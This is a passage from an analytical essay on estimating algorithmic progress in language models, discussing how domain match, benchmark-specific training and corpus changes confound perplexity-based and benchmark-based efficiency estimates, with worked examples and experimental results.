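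Differences due to scale remained after the extra training. Among the older models, a linear fit of MMLU accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variance before this training and 95% after practice on 64,000 examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also deliberately recreated the original gap by training some of the older models on the task, which gave them a lead much like that of the newer models. They then removed that lead by giving all of them the same practice.

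Newer models apparently lead on MMLU because they have become better at multiple-choice questions in general, and probably not because of leaked questions. They had no significant lead when the questions didn't list the answer choices and the model's answer was whichever choice it assigned the highest probability. On two other tests, they gained a large lead when the questions were rewritten in MMLU's format.

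Nobody appears to have applied this method to the historical perplexity record. A version for WikiText would need the following:

1. The weights of every model in the record, or a faithful retraining where the weights are lost or secret, as with GPT-3.
2. A shared preparation text, for which the WikiText-103 training set is the obvious choice. Researchers would first have to remove the article that it shares with the test set, along with reused paragraphs.
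3. Enough training for each model to stop improving on held-out Wikipedia text, which could take different settings for different models.
4. One scoring rule for all models, with losses converted to nats per word or bits per byte.

The WikiText-103 training set has 103 million tokens, between the amounts that worked for MMLU and GSM8K. The Penn Treebank's training set has under a million, which may be too few for a web-trained model to adapt fully to the dataset's unusual format.

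Suppose two models have the same size and amount of training data, but one trained only on web pages and the other's data included Wikipedia. Their WikiText losses are 2.30 and 1.95 nats. After both train on the WikiText articles, their losses are 1.80 and 1.72. The difference has shrunk from 0.35 nats to 0.08, and the 0.27 that disappeared was probably due to domain match. The remaining 0.08 reflects something that 103 million tokens of Wikipedia couldn't supply, such as a better method or generally better training text. Observational data can't separate these two parts, because a regression on published scores includes only the total difference of 0.35 nats.

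The overall estimate could still rise or fall. Early recurrent networks trained only on WikiText would gain little from this preparation. GPT-2, which was trained without Wikipedia, should gain a lot, so progress up to GPT-2 would look faster. Later models trained on Wikipedia should gain less, so progress after GPT-2 would look slower.

Leakage would also remain a problem, because a model that memorized a test article may still predict it unusually well after further training on other articles. Schaeffer and colleagues found, however, that such training can make networks forget some of what they memorized. The method also requires the evaluator to use more compute, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that suitable training data may be expensive or unavailable for many tasks.

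### Retraining old and new methods on one corpus

Hernandez and Brown trained every network on ImageNet so that changes in training data would not affect their comparison. In their C4 experiments, Gundlach and colleagues likewise trained every language-model design on the same corpus, used GPT-2's tokenizer throughout, and measured the loss on held-out C4 text.

Their old design was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the most common type of recurrent network before transformers. They compared it with a modern transformer and a "retro" one, in which they reversed four changes made since 2017. The networks had 1.6 to 29 million parameters. At this scale, all the tested innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separately measured savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the savings from some of the innovations must overlap.

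Adding published estimates for better datasets, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of the network, brings the total efficiency gain to about 76-fold, far below the perplexity-based estimate of 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from gains that grow with scale.

For each design, they fitted the loss above an irreducible 1.9 nats as

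$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-a}.$$

The exponent $a$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The changes made to transformers since 2017 barely affected the exponent, but the switch from LSTMs to transformers did. Setting the losses of the LSTM and the modern transformer equal shows how many times more compute the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute $C$:

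$$G(C) \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C^{\,0.39}.$$

A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss, 3.4 nats above the irreducible level, and 29-fold at 2.5 nats above it.

This growth can look like continual invention. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and $4.1^{0.39}$ is about 1.7, so enlarging the same transformer each year would appear to improve algorithmic efficiency by roughly 70% a year relative to LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues report about 63% for a modern transformer with a mixture-of-experts design. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage and therefore shows no yearly progress.

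Extrapolating to a 2023 training budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, they divide the total gain as follows:

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, with the balance of size and data then recommended | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

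The 2022 Chinchilla work proposed a better balance between model size and training data, recommending smaller models and more data than earlier advice had. This balance matters more at large scale.

The growing advantage of transformers is therefore a serious alternative to changing corpora as an explanation for the date terms, but the figures for 2023 are extrapolated very far. The largest network used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, by the usual count of six per parameter per token, so the extrapolation covers a factor of around 65,000 in compute.

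The setup may also have disadvantaged one design or the other. All the networks trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, too short to show how well transformers use distant text. The LSTM learned from stretches of 32 tokens at a time, and it had a single layer because two did worse. Gundlach and colleagues say they found little published guidance on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. One change in settings, turning off dropout (a standard precaution against overfitting), lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats.

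If the growing advantage over LSTMs were the only explanation, transformers of equal size trained on equal amounts of text should hardly have improved between 2019 and 2023. If changing corpora matter, these models should have improved much more on WikiText than on text unlike Wikipedia. Training on C4 alone can't test the second prediction.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by Steven Byrnes, uses the results of Gundlach and colleagues to argue that the estimate of an eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. In his view, the usual method keeps recording new gains from the one-time switch to transformers as developers scale them up. Byrnes estimates that improved learning algorithms have produced less than a tenfold gain in total since 2018, excluding the transformer and the better balance of model size and data. He lists separately methods that make long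 contexts practical, better use of hardware, and better data.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model whose developer, Andrej Karpathy, says that it matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests that this drop is the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of hardware and 8 from better data. He offers this only as a plausible division, and many others would fit equally well. He also says that he wrote the essay quickly and isn't an expert on training language models. However, an experiment can test his factor for data.

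### Training every method on every corpus

Researchers can measure the separate contributions of corpus and method by training each method on each corpus. Researchers did this in a September 2026 experiment that Gundlach and colleagues cite. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a public corpus and a published recipe for building and training a model. The corpora run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection of web pages, and the recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. All the models had the same tokenizer and context length.

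The experimenters used five compute budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. They looked for the best balance between model size and training tokens at each budget, then measured how the score improved with compute. To compare a new corpus with the 2019 corpus, they found the smallest budget at which the new corpus matched the 2019 corpus's score, then divided the 2019 corpus's budget by that budget. They evaluated the recipes in the same way.

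They chose not to compare the models by their loss on a fixed text, because the corpora differed. Any text they picked would have favoured the corpora most similar to it, which is the problem with WikiText. Instead they used ten relatively easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At the largest budget, better data had improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years and better recipes 3.7-fold:

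| Source of improvement, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer corpora | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Newer recipes | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both together | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

If the first two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold. The experimenters compared the 2019 recipe and corpus with the 2025 ones and measured a joint gain of only a third of that. They also report that adding one number for the recipe and one for the corpus accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores, and conclude that the two kinds of improvement barely interact. That may be true of the scores, but it evidently doesn't carry over to compute. Anyone who splits the total gain between data and methods has to say how they divided the overlap.

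The Pile ranked below OpenWebText, although it is newer and larger. The experimenters think that many of its specialist sources, such as patents and code, help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. OpenWebText's smaller size was not a disadvantage, because at 20 tokens per parameter the largest budget allows a model of about 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has roughly 9 billion. The Pile's exact position is uncertain because its value is an extrapolation and one recipe was unstable when trained on it.

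In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the network trained on the Pile did clearly better on WikiText than networks trained on other web corpora, but they did not compare it with OpenWebText. A corpus can thus look much better on an encyclopedia test and worse on school-type questions. A similar reversal occurred among the recipes at the largest budget, where one called NeoX scored below GPT-2 on the tests but had a lower loss on held-out educational web pages.

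The same dependence on the test casts some doubt on the 12.0-fold gain from data. UltraFineWeb was filtered with a classifier trained to recognize pages that improve a model's performance. If those pages resemble the questions in the ten tests, part of the gain is another form of domain match. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that "higher-quality" corpora in general may simply contain more data relevant to the test tasks. One could check this by training every network in the experiment on the same practice set of multiple-choice questions and then measuring the gains again.

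Test scores are also noisy. The experimenters trained at least three networks with different random starting points for each compute curve, but only one for each combination of recipe and corpus in the full grid. When scores rise slowly with compute, a small error in the score causes a large error in the estimated compute gain. For example, if ten times the compute adds six points, a one-point error changes the estimated gain by a factor of about 1.5. The experimenters say the true uncertainty for recipes is greater than their error bars show, because they could tune few settings besides the learning rate.

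Testing on small models probably makes data look more important than it is for the largest models, because poor text takes up a greater share of a small network's capacity. Strict filtering also leaves fewer pages, so a developer with a very large training budget would have to repeat them many times. Recipes may look less important than they are. Many recipe changes keep large training runs stable or reduce the computation needed for long contexts, and neither benefit shows up in networks of a few hundred million parameters.

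A 2025 essay that Byrnes draws on had proposed much the same experiment. The essay argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that compute doesn't explain, because much of it is progress in data. Its main example is that Qwen3, a Chinese model, is far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite an almost identical architecture. The essay attributes nearly all of this difference to Qwen3 having more training data, and data much closer to the capabilities that developers test. It is based on professional experience and gives no measurements of its own. The 2026 experiment supports the essay's ranking of data above methods, at least for small models and easy tests.

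### Replacing perplexity with a combined task score

Some estimates of efficiency no longer use perplexity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many task benchmarks into one measure of capability. Most task benchmarks are useful for only a few years before the best models answer nearly every question correctly, so no single benchmark covers the whole period. The paper's framework puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, which lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

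A simple version of such a framework gives each model $m$ a capability $c_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $d_b$, and predicts the score as

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_m-d_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one a unit above it scores 73%. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, and a later model scores 73% on that test and 27% on a harder one. A third model takes only the harder test and scores 50%. The later model is then one unit above the old one and one unit below the third, so the third is two units above the old one. Researchers can then estimate efficiency by measuring how much less compute newer models need to reach a given capability.

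Ho, Denain and colleagues don't have to assume how capability grows over time or with compute, whereas the augmented scaling law builds in a constant yearly rate. Their estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Their approach also doesn't rely on the Penn Treebank or WikiText, so training on Wikipedia no longer gives a model a direct advantage on the test text.

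Developers can instead train on material that suits particular benchmarks. A seven-point lead at equal compute, like the one on MMLU before the models were equally prepared, would raise a score of 60% to 67%. In the simple framework, that adds 0.30 to the model's capability as judged by that benchmark. If only one benchmark in ten were affected, averaging would reduce the error to about 0.03. But adding multiple-choice practice improves scores on every multiple-choice test, so averaging those tests does not reduce the error.

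The rough agreement with the perplexity estimate is therefore weak confirmation. It suggests that the content of WikiText and the Penn Treebank isn't the only reason measured progress looks fast. But both estimates of progress in methods include gains that come from training text closer to the test, whether the test is an encyclopedia article or an exam question. Researchers could separate those gains only by giving the models equal preparation before combining their scores, or by retraining old and new methods on the same corpora.
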